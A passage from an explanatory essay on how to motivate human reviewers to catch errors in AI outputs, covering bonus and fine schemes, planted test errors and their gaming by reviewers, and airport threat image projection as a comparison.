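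But the cost may rise less steeply than the simple formula suggests. For more complicated rules, such as a bonus for a perfect month, Yin and colleagues proved only that, if reviewers are indifferent to risk, the cost must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1 ÷ *p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. When that rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, this minimum triples, while the simple bonus rises a hundredfold.

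The result also depends on the employer never taking money back. Suppose an employer paid a flat wage and fined reviewers $125 for each mistake. If 0.1% of outputs contained errors, a careful reviewer would let through two errors in every 10,000 outputs and pay an average of 2.5 cents in fines per output, which a slightly higher wage would cover. Few people would accept such a fine, and it may be illegal in many places. The threat of dismissal works similarly, but it also gives reviewers a strong reason to avoid hard cases.

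Reviewers in these models care only about money and effort. Many real reviewers also take pride in their work, as Kolstad's surgeons did, but pride may not help much if checking lowers a reviewer's score. In the sign-off example, checking produces more wrongful rejections than caught errors, so no bonus for plain accuracy would make it worthwhile.

Some experimental evidence suggests that better AI makes people less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a researcher hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, some with an algorithm's recommendations. Recruiters with the better algorithm put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. These recruiters knew something about their algorithm's quality, but many reviewers may misjudge how good theirs is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how such misjudgments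 affect effort, and therefore whether more capable AI leads to better results.

### Hidden test cases

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching errors that the employer has planted. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a random share of tasks, *ρ*, and pays a bonus *b* each time the reviewer corrects one. In the simplified version, checking is now worthwhile if *ρ* × *d* × *b* is greater than *k*, regardless of the AI's own error rate.

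With 5% of the queue seeded, and the same 10 cents of effort and 80% catch rate, the bonus has to be just over $2.50 per caught error. Reviewers earn it on only 4% of outputs, so it costs the employer about 10 cents per output on average, whether the AI is wrong 2% or 0.1% of the time. The employer also pays for creating the seeded cases and for the time people spend on them.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on real data from an opinion survey and a study of proteins. In the survey, it cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80%, but part of the saving came from choosing more carefully which items to label. The reviewers were simulated and behaved as the theory assumes. Nobody has yet shown that real reviewers would behave this way.

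In a review queue where moderators only approve or reject the AI's decisions, they can catch every seeded error by rejecting everything. A labelling task may not have this weakness. Yin and colleagues pay for the correct answer, which a labeller has to work out. In the example above, a moderator who rejected everything would earn about 12.5 cents per output with no effort, more than a careful moderator. The employer therefore also has to check for wrongful rejections, for example by seeding some correct decisions and deducting money when moderators reject them.

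The number of seeded errors also affects how suspicious a reviewer should be. If 2% of the outputs in an ordinary queue are wrong, an output with some odd feature might have a 20% chance of being wrong. If a fifth of the queue is seeded with similar errors, that chance rises to about 77%, and a reviewer who wants a good score will reject the output. But 80% of the AI's real outputs with that feature are still fine. If the employer seeds only 1% of the queue, the chance rises from 20% to just 27%.

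Reviewers may learn to spot the tests and be careful only on those. Yin and colleagues suggest building tests from real AI mistakes that people later corrected, because these look natural. TSPA warns that old cases may not reflect what reviewers see now, and that a post about an imminent threat looks strange once the danger has passed. Ideally, reviewers could not tell whether an output is a test until they had already checked it.

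### Fake weapons in real luggage

For more than 20 years, airports have projected fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The software shows screeners whether they caught or missed each one. This technique, threat image projection, tests screeners without real weapons and gives them practice at finding things they almost never see.

Practice matters because people often miss rare items. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A reviewer of a very accurate AI system faces a similar task, where errors are rare. The volunteers missed tools even though they were trying to find them, so money alone might not solve the problem.

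Wolfe and colleagues later tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners on simulated bags (2013, *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*). In the first three rounds, at most 5% of bags contained a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. In the next round, half of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners got feedback on every answer. When threats became rare again, the screeners found more of them than they had at the start.

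They had also become more willing to call a bag suspicious, as one would expect of people who had just seen a lot of threats, so part of the improvement came from flagging more bags rather than from seeing better. The study used a short period of practice at the end of training, so it is only indirect evidence about fake threats scattered through a normal shift.

Flagging more bags may be worthwhile for an airport, since a second look takes a few minutes and a missed bomb could kill hundreds of people. Rejecting more of an AI system's decisions can be less worthwhile in content moderation, where each wrongly rejected removal leaves a harmful post online.

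It is hard to tell how closely the fake threats resemble real ones. American screeners find thousands of guns a year, but nobody knows how many they miss, so there is no complete set of real threats to compare with the fake ones. Screeners might also recognise images they have seen before, or notice an object that looks out of place among the others in the bag.

Security can look very different when it is tested with real objects. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Some had hidden the items on their bodies, which can't be tested with projected images. A screener could therefore do well on fake images at a checkpoint that lets most weapons through. Similarly, a moderator could catch every seeded error but miss real mistakes of another kind.

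The right answer for a projected gun is known because the software put the gun there. An employer can plant AI mistakes in the same way, by changing a correct decision to a wrong one, but this works best for mistakes that are clear once someone looks. It can't produce a right answer for the post from Tigray whose caption might be a boast or a news report. To use that post as a test, the employer would first need people who know the language and the war to agree on a verdict. If they can't agree, marking a moderator wrong for either choice would measure luck or conformity and give moderators a good reason to skip similar posts.
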